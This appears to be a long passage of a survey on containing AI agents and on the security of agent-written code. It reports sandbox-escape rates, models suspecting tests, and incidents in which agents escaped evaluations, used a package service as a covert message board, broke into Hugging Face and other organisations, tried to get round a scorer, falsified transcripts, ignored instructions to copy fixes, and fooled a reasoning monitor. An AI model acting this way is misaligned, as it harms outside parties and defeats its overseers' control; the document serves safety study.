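O'Rahilly and Kaviani measure whether the model reaches or tries to reach outside the sandbox, whether it uses what it finds there, and whether that use goes beyond any reasonable reading of the task. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives figures for the second measure. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports these figures for more than 1,800 scenarios, very likely a version of Siren. A model could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping, and a crossing meant using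 credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

| Model | Used something outside (system card) | Used it without reasonable permission (Siren) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 0.6–1.6% |

Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 differ by about four scenarios, too few to show that either model is safer. The fall from 39% to 3.1% is far too large to be chance, but Anthropic cannot fully explain it. According to Clubic, Mythos 5.2's use of outside resources fell during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and reward.

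The four most recent models in Siren, including Mythos 5.2, looked outside the sandbox or tried to in 21–32% of scenarios, so Mythos 5.2's rate of 3.1% does not mean that it stayed inside the rest of the time. Whether that matters depends on what is outside. If the files next to the sandbox are private medical records, an agent does harm just by reading them, and the 21–32% range is more relevant than the 3.1% rate.

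In a typical case of misuse, the agent finds a password outside the sandbox and uses it to run a command, after reasoning that the task allows this. The researchers interpret this as the model putting task completion ahead of security. Such an agent may respond to clearer instructions, so they added a description of the sandbox and six rules to the prompt. One rule required the agent to stop and report when a task needs access it lacks. With these additions, the models reached outside the sandbox 68–96% less often. The most recent models did so in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, but Mythos 5 still did so in nearly a quarter.

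The researchers also gave the models one tool for reporting weaknesses to the people who run the sandbox and another for checking whether a different model had already reported one. IT之家's *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a Chinese news report, says that combining these tools with the rules and auto mode reduced misuse to 0.1% for Mythos 5 and to zero for the other five models. These measures are easy to add and worth adopting, but most of them work only if the model cooperates. Siren uses routine tasks, so its results don't show whether the rules would still work if a prompt injection told the agent to ignore them.

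Anthropic cautions that Siren's percentages are not estimates of risk in real use. Every scenario has a weakness and a temptation, and the models ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products. Ordinary tasks rarely combine these conditions, so models probably cross boundaries much less often in normal use. But real sandboxes do have weaknesses. During external testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

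### Models that suspect a test

The low rates for recent models are harder to interpret because those models often suspect that they are in a test. In Siren, the four most recent models mentioned that they might be in a test in 43–67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older ones. O'Rahilly and Kaviani do not know how much of the lower rates comes from training and how much from suspicion. If suspicion explains much of the difference, the same models could cross boundaries more often in real work.

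Anthropic's wider audit of Mythos 5.2 leaves the same doubt. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic examined the model's internal states and linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But the system card gives little or no indication of how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much, so readers cannot tell how far to adjust the 3.1%.

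A model could also be less careful if it believes it is being tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The models did have access, and they broke into real systems.

Removing clues from a test environment might make its results more reliable, but this is difficult. Even after a tester removes details like those that revealed AISI's identity to OpenClaw, an agent may still become suspicious because the task itself is unusual, for example if a password is easy to find outside a broken sandbox.

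### Requirements for a safe test environment

A model that is good at finding flaws may find them in the test environment as well as in its target. In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) conclude that the test environment must be more secure than the agent's target. Otherwise the agent may find it easier to break out and steal the answers than to do the task. They recommend hardware-enforced isolation, storing the answers where the agent cannot access them, and recording the agent's actions from outside its environment.

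They also suggest canaries, which are random values hidden in places where an agent has no legitimate reason to look. If a canary appears in the agent's output, the agent has looked somewhere it should not have, and the testers should discard its score.

SandboxEscapeBench and Siren both place the weak sandbox inside a stronger one. The Trail of Bits tester used no outer sandbox. The agent started on the host computer and worked in the virtual machine over a remote connection, because its escape attempts could crash the virtual machine. The tester accepted the risk because the computer held nothing important. The agent's successful escape also matters for SandboxEscapeBench, whose outer layer is a virtual machine. AISI describes that layer as hardened, but testers will need to keep strengthening it as models improve.

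Abdelnabi and colleagues propose testing an environment's security by telling an agent to cheat and giving it a fixed budget, such as $10,000. If the agent cannot break the environment within that budget, the testers treat it as secure enough. Saltzer and Schroeder's doubts about such estimates still apply, so the result is only a rough guide. Testers would have to repeat the check with each new model. They also need to replace the benchmark tasks, because models may learn the solutions from public write-ups. AISI keeps a private set of tasks for its own use.

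The environment also needs a reliable limit on network access. OpenAI describes two outside evaluations in which its models could reach the internet, one by design and one because of a configuration error. AISI deliberately allowed internet access in its cyber tests, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI no longer allows internet access by default.

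Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations after incidents of this kind and published new rules on 31 August, a date given in Kelly's *Anthropic Audited 141,006 Eval Runs, Then Wrote Rules for Everyone*. Collab365's *Anthropic makes agent evaluations stop on sandbox escape* lists the main requirements:

- a hardened sandbox with no internet connection
- explicit instructions about what the agent may attack
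- a check for ways out before each run
- live monitoring that can block an action, end the run and alert a person

Marchand and colleagues first ran SandboxEscapeBench in containers that could connect to the internet, which would not meet the first requirement. AISI had allowed access so that agents could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. Removing the connection makes a test safer but less realistic, and an agent tested offline may appear less capable than it is.

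## What incident reports show about containment failures

Anthropic and AISI tightened their testing rules in August 2026 because agents under test had attacked the systems of real people and companies. OpenAI had disclosed the largest such case in July. Reports on these incidents show how safeguards failed in working systems, including in ways nobody had thought to test for.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

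In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent tries to turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. Agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report attributes most of the activity to an internal research model trained to be persistent, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. Both ran without the filters and automated reviewers used in OpenAI's products because the company wanted to measure the models' full capabilities.

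The agents worked in containers with no direct internet connection. They got software packages through Artifactory, JFrog's package service, which OpenAI ran on its own network. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) describes Artifactory as the agents' only permitted route out. Many workloads logged in to it with the same credential, which let them store files as well as download packages. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart could therefore leave files for one another.

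On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file that its environment lacked and left a note in Artifactory asking for it. Other agents found such notes and wrote their own, and the service became a message board. They did not need to exploit a vulnerability to do this. By 26 May, agents had also found a flaw that let them reach the internet through Artifactory. An internal team noticed an agent using the message board at about that time but, according to Green, did nothing about it.

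A second warning came a month later. On 26 June, ExploitGym agents used the shared credential and another flaw to gain administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Staff traced the activity to the ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

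The agents' traffic crashed Artifactory on 4 July. Responders then discovered the administrator-level break-in, took the service offline and rebuilt it. They removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the functions the agents had exploited and reported the flaw to JFrog. But testing resumed on 7 July, before incident response leaders knew how much the agents had been communicating. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online.

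The agents also set up a new message board, this time using the names of folders in Artifactory. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that the new board required only the permissions for installing packages. Removing the shared credential had not closed what Lampson would have called a storage channel.

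On 9 July, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its container and tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, as designed, but they were also designed to allow connections to the package service, Artifactory. The agent then got out through Artifactory, using a flaw that JFrog, its maker, did not know about.

Over the next four days, agents found Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed online and used them together with flaws in the company's systems. They ran commands on 41 of the workers that process its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, according to The Decoder.

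Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer concerned about its own data. The alert that led OpenAI to the cause came on 19 July, while agents were attacking its internal systems. Staff began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud account and escaped from an Artifactory container through a published flaw in the Linux kernel. Green says the flaw was already weeks old when OpenAI rebuilt the service without patching it. On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same attack.

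### Impossible tasks and the agents' aims

Many of the agents had tasks that they probably could not solve. In OpenAI's tests, no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), yet 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. If that figure counts each task once, the agents discussed at most about 16 of the 700 tasks that some model had solved.

An evaluator could probably prevent much of this behaviour by removing impossible tasks, although the 93% figure does not isolate their effect. Agents were also more likely to join the message board the longer they worked, and an agent with a hopeless task presumably works longer. Training contributed too. Attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure became more common during one of the research model's training runs, and some had earned a reward.

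METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the new message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on another company. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. They already knew how to produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them and were trying to get around that check. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built such a check.

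### What OpenAI changed

The repair of 5 and 6 July closed the particular flaws that agents had used but kept Artifactory as a route out. After 20 July, OpenAI removed Artifactory from the environment altogether. Its other changes address failures at several points in the sequence:

| Failure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agents reached the internet through the package service. | High-risk workloads may have no direct or indirect internet access, apart from a cached service for specific tasks. |
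| Many workloads shared one credential. | OpenAI removed it from new workloads during the July rebuild. |
| Agents broke out of containers. | Untrusted code must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. The sandbox and the surrounding cluster each enforce their own network limits. |
| Agents with administrator rights opened new connections to the internet. | Independent firewalls enforce the limits, and further controls stop workloads from changing their own network boundaries. |
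| A published kernel flaw remained unpatched. | OpenAI is developing tools that use its models to search for vulnerabilities and test its safeguards regularly. |
| Staff saw warnings in May and June but let the runs continue. | The most severe alerts reach staff at any hour. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. |
| Staff took hours to begin stopping the runs on 19 July. | OpenAI is developing a tool that can halt all evaluations of a given type. |

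The rule on pausing may be the most valuable of these, because it would have applied in June, before the agents attacked Hugging Face. But a pause helps only if staff use it to find the cause. OpenAI interrupted its tests in July, then restarted them two days later without understanding how the agents were communicating.

OpenAI has also tested other safeguards on records of the incident. It says its current monitor, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. In a new version of the test, Codex's usual harness and instructions cut attacks on infrastructure to less than 1% of the earlier rate. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI ran the tests knowing what had happened. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, which did not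 happen in June.

### Anthropic's evaluation runs

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of those runs, which made up three incidents, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

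Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had misunderstood each other about the set-up, so the machines had a live internet connection and the models did not have to break out of anything to use it. Claude's prompt incorrectly described the machines as having no internet access.

In one test, the invented target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, downloaded user data and deleted records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it over about an hour. An internal research model broke into a third organisation, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

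Checking the network connection before each run would have revealed the error. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. In its August rules, the company also asks testers to confirm that each task is solvable and to phrase limits as instructions. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if a connection turns out to exist, whereas the statement "You do not have internet access" becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

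Anthropic at first judged the incidents to be closer to operational failures than to model failures. It changed its mind in September, after rerunning parts of the PyPI incident with clearer evidence that the internet was real. In these reruns, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater risk of harm but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The models correctly said that the environment was simulated, so these rates may not apply to real systems.

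Anthropic also tested its monitors on the incidents. Its live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reads models' reasoning afterwards missed the PyPI incident, because Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation and the monitor also treated this as true. OpenAI's similar monitor may have the same weakness.

### AISI's report of August 2026

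AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security challenge by seven models, including the runs of Claude Mythos 5 mentioned earlier. The agents had internet access by design. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

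No agent escaped the sandbox or attacked AISI's own systems. The sandbox protected AISI but not outsiders, because it placed few limits on what an agent could do on the internet. AISI says it found no evidence of real harm, but admits that in several cases the outcome depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier.

The behaviour began on 25 July. Three days later, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic leaving a test machine, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. AISI had no real-time monitor for the tests and is now adding one. It is also introducing finer network controls, which its other evaluations already had.

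As with ExploitGym, badly specified tasks contributed to the problem. Some prompts wrongly led the agent to believe it could not succeed without exceeding its remit. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions, so fixing the tasks would not have prevented all of the misbehavior. AISI will now check that each task can be solved by the intended route.

### Disclosures in September and October

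In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had interfered with US government websites, including those of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, lists four kinds of behaviour: running commands on a server through a basic flaw, submitting forms on real websites, getting around restrictions on data, and avoiding limits in a tool that fetches web pages.

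Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes an evaluation in which Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's online analysis tool and exploited a flaw in the server to finish its calculations. In another evaluation, Mythos 5 took access tokens that a local government's property map sends to visitors' browsers and used them to query the map's server directly. While an Anthropic researcher was using Mythos 5 internally, the model used a token that a state agency's public dashboard gives to any visitor to query the agency's database without paying the fee. Anthropic said in September that the behaviour in its earlier incidents was unlikely to occur unless somebody told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The October cases are much milder, but they suggest that Claude also works around obstacles instead of stopping when it is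 not in a security test.

Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions forbade logging in and sharing personal information, but did not mention submitting forms. Any list of prohibitions can have a gap like this. If the agent's browser had only been able to read pages, the instructions would not have needed to cover forms.

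Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It has stopped running some public tests, moved others offline and restricted its web-fetching tool. It rates the real-world effects as minimal. The Philadelphia police flagged the tip as spam but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

### Flaws in products, and what an allowlist grants

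Outside researchers have also found containment failures in products that customers use. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in Claude Code like the one described earlier, which let a project's code run before the user had agreed to trust it. In the simplest case, the project's settings included a command that Claude Code ran at startup. Anthropic fixed the flaws and advises other developers to treat opening a project as cautiously as a request from the internet.

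A similar problem arises when a trusted program outside the sandbox acts on a file that an agent wrote inside it, as with the Git hooks described earlier. In a larger-scale case from OpenAI's incident, an agent replaced a trusted container image in Artifactory's store with its own, so other workloads could have downloaded and run the replacement. OpenAI found no evidence that any did. Hugging Face's servers, however, did process datasets that agents had written to attack them. The agent's own sandbox can be intact in such cases, since a program with more privileges takes the harmful step. That program should treat the agent's files as untrusted and, if it has to run them, use a separate sandbox.

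Anthropic learned from the Cowork leak that an allowlist entry grants every function at the approved address, and the same lesson applies to most of these incidents. OpenAI approved Artifactory for downloading packages, but Artifactory could also store files, fetch pages from other sites and run add-on programs. PyPI allows uploads as well as downloads. GitHub, which AISI's agents could reach, lets anyone open an account, propose code and write to strangers. Package registries and GitHub appear on many coding agents' allowlists, including the one in the earlier charting package example.

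An allowlist is safer if it specifies operations as well as addresses. For a package service, it might allow each agent only to download approved packages with its own credential. The proxy that Anthropic added to Cowork does part of this. It checks whose account a request uses and blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. OpenAI's agents exploited that kind of function in Artifactory.

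A narrow rule still depends on the service to enforce it, and flaws in Artifactory let agents exceed their permissions. If an agent needs packages only at the start of a task, it is safer to install them first and then disconnect, as the cloud version of Codex does by default.

### Ordinary errors and the limits of sandboxing

Much of what went wrong would be familiar to security teams that have never worked with AI: an open connection, a shared password, an unpatched kernel and an alert that nobody acted on. Anthropic still believes that its incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. Isolation would probably have prevented AISI's incident too. These cases support the view that companies mainly need to do conventional security properly.

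The events Green recounts in his post suggest that sandboxing alone is not enough to contain such agents. OpenAI's agents escaped partly by finding flaws that the software's maker did not know about, so OpenAI could not have fixed them by applying updates. Agents also kept finding ways out after the repairs. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model because an agent had used DNS, the system for looking up site names, to contact an outside chatbot.

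The DNS case gives some support to both views. OpenAI could have blocked this route with conventional measures, such as the limits on name lookups that Docker applies and NVIDIA recommends. But it had been tightening its research network for two months and had missed this route.

Most of the individual causes were configuration errors, but avoiding every such error is hard. A mistake that a human intruder might never find is much more dangerous when hundreds of persistent agents are searching and sharing what they learn. OpenAI concludes that each security goal needs several independent safeguards, so that an attacker has to defeat all of them.

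Better-behaved models would help, but they are not yet a dependable safeguard. The research model in Anthropic's third incident stopped when it realised its target was real, but when Anthropic reran the incident from earlier points, the same model usually continued the attack. Human responders are also fallible, as OpenAI's June alert showed. An automatic monitor that blocks the action and ends the run is therefore a sensible addition to a sandbox. Anthropic has built one, and OpenAI is working on a system that ends a test if staff do not respond to an alert.

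### Why these reports cannot give a failure rate

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities for failure. Anthropic's first review found 6 harmful runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI found 10 in 122, or about 1 in 12, which is nearly 2,000 times as high, although Mythos 5 was involved in both.

Most of that difference probably comes from what each organisation counted. AISI's runs all involved a difficult security challenge with the internet open. Anthropic counted every run in which it thought Claude could have obtained access, and many of those may have been properly sealed. Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and raised its total to seven harmful runs, which lowered the apparent rate to about 1 in 69 million even though the models had not changed.

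The number of failures is also uncertain, because an organisation may discover an incident late or not at all.

| Incident | Began | Discovered | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | OpenAI was investigating an attack on its own systems |
| AISI's security challenge | 25 July | 28 July | Monitoring noticed unusual traffic |
| Claude Haiku 4.5's false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | Anthropic was reviewing transcripts |
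| A fourth security-test incident, involving Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | Anthropic was gathering transcripts for METR |

Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident. Two of the organisations in its July report had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, so similar break-ins could have gone unnoticed at companies that never searched their records.

The records may be unreliable. METR's team relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand long transcripts, and says those agents often made mistakes. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive.

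Even with perfect records, it is unclear what should count as one failure. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face through a shared message board, so they were not 700 independent failures. Most of the 19 actions in AISI's report came from one agent's sustained effort. The most serious incidents also happened in security tests with safeguards turned off, so a failure rate from those tests would not apply to a programmer using a coding agent with its normal protections.

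After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that they proved the risk was no longer hypothetical but did not establish an industry pattern. Several more cases have followed, but they still come from a few organisations that looked for problems and published what they found. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the US government now requires AI companies to notify the parties affected by such incidents. This may give a more complete count of failures, but not of runs without incident.

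## How secure the code that agents write is

A sandbox limits an agent while it works, but the code the agent writes usually runs elsewhere later, with real users and data. In 2021, before agents were common, Hammond Pearce and colleagues studied GitHub Copilot, which then only completed code that a programmer had started. They chose situations where a careless completion would create a vulnerability, and about 40% of Copilot's completions were vulnerable, as Kraishan (2026) recounts in *Not All Agents Are Equal*.

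### From code snippets to running programs

Each Copilot task needed about 20 lines of code. Pearce's team judged the results by reading them and using a static analyser, which looks for flaws in source code without running it.

This method does not test whether the code works, so it would find no vulnerabilities in a function that does nothing. Static analysers also raise many false alarms. In *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined 120 pieces of agent-written code that an analyser had flagged. They judged 11.4% vulnerable, 39.0% risky under certain conditions and 49.6% harmless.

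Newer benchmarks therefore run the code and attack it. CWEval, from 2025, has 119 short tasks, each with tests of whether the code works and how it handles an attack. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) describes one task, which is to write a function that stores a user's text in the header of a web response. A small open model wrote code that stored the text without checking it. The function worked, but an attacker could have added their own header lines by including a line break in the text. Across four open models, 29.2% of the working solutions failed the security tests.

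Strong models now do well on tasks this short. Without security advice, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote working code in 84.7% of attempts and code that was both working and secure in 81.2%. These results are only partly reassuring, because programmers also ask agents for more than single functions.

### LSCBench: 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave agents much larger jobs in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. Their benchmark, LSCBench, appeared in October 2026 and starts from 150 real vulnerabilities. Of these, 115 have public CVE numbers, and the other 35 come from Java applications that security experts modelled on flaws in their own companies' software.

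For each vulnerability, the researchers removed the flawed code from the project and had an agent write it again. They varied how much code they removed, creating 450 tasks at three sizes. In the smallest tasks, they removed only the functions around the flaw (a median of 94 lines). In the next size, they removed whole files (480 lines), and in the largest, much or all of the project's source code (2,480 lines). The agent received a detailed description of what the code must do, with no mention of security. It could build and run the project, but had no internet access and only one attempt.

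Hidden tests then grade the code. The functional tests check ordinary behaviour, and the security tests attack the running program. Wu and colleagues rewrote the tests they had inherited for the public vulnerabilities, because many of these tests only searched the code for particular words. To check the new tests, they pasted the fix into the vulnerable code as comments, which changes the text but not the behaviour. Any security test that this still-vulnerable code passed was unfit for use.

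The benchmark has two main measures. The functional pass rate is the share of tasks whose code passes the functional tests. The functional-and-secure rate is the share of all tasks whose code passes both the functional and the security tests. Wu and colleagues do not count code that passes only the security tests as a success, because an empty program could pass them.

One task shows how code can work and still be unsafe. The agent has to rebuild a service that runs the system's `mount` command, which makes a disk or folder available at a chosen location. The locations come from stored settings that a user may have written. In simplified form, the agent can run the command in two ways:

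```
safe:    start the program "mount" with the arguments [source, target]
unsafe:  give a shell the text "mount " + source + " " + target
```

Both versions mount the disk correctly, but the unsafe one passes the stored path to a shell, which treats some characters as the start of a new command. A user who puts such a character in the path can make the server run a command of their choice. Claude Fable 5 and three other models wrote the safe version. Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3 wrote the unsafe one, and their code passed every functional test.

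Over the whole benchmark, most of the working code was vulnerable:

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code | Works and is secure at all three sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% | 8.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% | 6.7% |
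| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% | 2.0% |

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol differ by only two tasks, so the results do not show which is better. In these results, how often a model's code worked was a poor guide to how often it was secure. Kimi-K3 had the highest functional pass rate but the lowest rate of code that was both functional and secure. Nearly three quarters of Fable 5's solutions that passed the functional tests contained the vulnerability.

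### The safeguards that agents leave out

The results varied widely with the type of weakness. These rates combine all six models:

| Type of weakness | What secure code has to do | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Stay within the memory it has reserved | 34.3% |
| File handling | Keep to the intended folders and file types | 24.3% |
| Injection | Stop data from acting as a command | 23.9% |
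| Deserialisation | Refuse to create arbitrary objects from a stored file | 19.0% |
| Access control | Check that the user may do this | 18.3% |
| Input validation | Reject harmful values | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | Refuse to fetch from forbidden places | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | Leave private data out of its output | 0.7% |

Wu and colleagues attribute the pattern to where a programmer would learn that a safeguard is needed. A careful programmer checks whether a list is empty before reading its first item, whatever the program is for, but can't tell from a function's code which files a server may show to strangers. The bottom two rows cover only 15 of the 150 vulnerabilities, but nearly every attempt on them failed. Only 1 of the 144 attempts on information exposure produced working, secure code.

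In one of those tasks, the agent had to restore a few settings, including a password, in syft, a tool that lists the components of a piece of software. The neighbouring settings all appeared in the tool's reports, and all six models treated the password the same way, so it appeared in reports that users publish. The fix, marking two fields as private, is easy to write, but the agent has to realise that the password differs from the neighbouring settings.

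The agents' own testing rarely made their code more secure. For example, Kimi-K3 rebuilt a service that imports configuration files and wrote 33 checks for it, one of which led it to fix a problem with corrupt files. None of the checks used a malicious file. The service passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests.

The code that agents wrote for larger tasks was no less secure. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that was both functional and secure on 20.0% of the smallest tasks and 30.7% of the largest. Wu and colleagues suggest that when an agent fills a small gap, the surrounding code leads it back to the original, flawed design, whereas an agent that writes a whole module can choose its own design. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 also sometimes reproduced the original code from memory, including the flaw.

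For 198 of the 450 tasks, at least one of the six models wrote working, secure code. A second model might therefore catch some of the first one's mistakes, but someone would still need a way to tell which version was secure.

LSCBench cannot show how much of agents' everyday code is vulnerable, because every task contains a known trap, and when choosing public vulnerabilities the researchers favoured those with complicated fixes and those in large projects. But the security tests check only for the original type of flaw, so code that passes may have others. The Qwen team at Alibaba helped build the benchmark and Qwen3.8-Max wrote the task descriptions, though the model's middling score gives no sign that this helped it.

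### Results for newer models

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent models on SusVibes, a benchmark built from 186 features of open-source Python projects. "Vibe coding" means describing the software you want and accepting an agent's code with little review. Each feature was first written with a vulnerability that somebody later fixed, and the agent has to write the feature again from a description. In the original tests, Claude 4 Sonnet, using an open-source harness called SWE-agent, produced working code for 57.0% of tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8%.

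Endor Labs, which sells security software, has since run SusVibes on commercial agents. In April 2026, the best functional-and-secure rate it found was 17.3%, for GPT-5.4 in Codex. Compagna (2026), in *Is AI Coding Safe?*, concluded that agents were getting better at writing working code but not at writing safe code. That conclusion is now out of date. By mid-2026, Endor Labs' *Agent Security League* listed a best rate of 24.0%. In September, Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, reported 37.4% for Claude Fable 5.1 and a slightly lower rate for GPT-6 Astra.

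Fable 5.1's code worked in 87.2% of tasks, but 57% of the working solutions were vulnerable. Haynes puts the cost of each secure solution at about $10, but estimates that the same run created about $7,800 of work for human reviewers, who must read every solution to tell which are secure.

Some of the improvement may not be real, because SusVibes uses public projects whose fixes are also public. Compagna found that Claude Opus 4.6 in SWE-agent had used the project's history to find the answer in 163 of 200 tasks, despite instructions not to look there. Endor Labs now leaves out results that it identifies as copied. Its later audit found that the most common form of cheating it could confirm was recalling a published fix from training, which is harder to detect than opening the project's history. The company also corrected its scoring, which raised the rate for the same GPT-5.4 run from 17.3%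 to 21.8%. Neither problem seems large enough to explain the rise from 17.3% to 37.4%, but nobody outside the company has checked.

The harness also affects the score. Endor Labs argues that it matters as much as the model, because GPT-5.5 did better in Cursor than in Codex. The model produced working code for 84.9% of tasks in Cursor and 62.6% in Codex, but code that was both working and secure for only 24.0% and 22.4%. Most of the additional working solutions in Cursor were therefore vulnerable.

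### Why benchmarks give such different rates

BaxBench and SecureVibeBench differ from LSCBench in their tasks and in the source of the flaws. In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) gave models 392 tasks, each to write the complete server side of a web application, and then attacked the results. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, Farinha (2026) ran 28 of these tasks with Claude Opus 4.5. Of the model's programs, 26 worked, and 17 of those were also secure.

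SecureVibeBench has 105 tasks from C and C++ projects. For each task, Chen and colleagues found the change in which a developer introduced a memory flaw, then gave the agent the same job at the same point in the project's history. The best agent produced working, secure code for 23.8% of the tasks.

| Benchmark | What the agent writes | Model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
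|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval | A short function | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.7% | 81.2% | 96% |
| BaxBench (28 tasks) | The server side of a web application | Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 61% | 65% |
| SecureVibeBench | A change to a C or C++ project | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.7% | 23.8% | 51% |
| SusVibes | A feature in a Python project | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |
| LSCBench | A function, whole files or much of a project | Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 28% |

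How the tasks were chosen probably matters more to these differences than the age of the models or the length of the tasks. CWEval and BaxBench use tasks that their own researchers wrote. The other three benchmarks consist mostly or entirely of jobs that a human developer had already got wrong, so they are likely to contain traps that are easy to miss. Model age does not explain the differences, since Fable 5 is newer than Opus 4.5 and scored much lower. Task length explains little, since the code written for LSCBench's longest tasks was no less secure than the code for its shortest.

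The mix of weaknesses a benchmark tests also affects its results. SecureVibeBench covers only memory safety. The two benchmarks' overall results are very different, but on LSCBench's memory-safety tasks, 44% of the six models' working code was secure, which is close to SecureVibeBench's 51% in the table.

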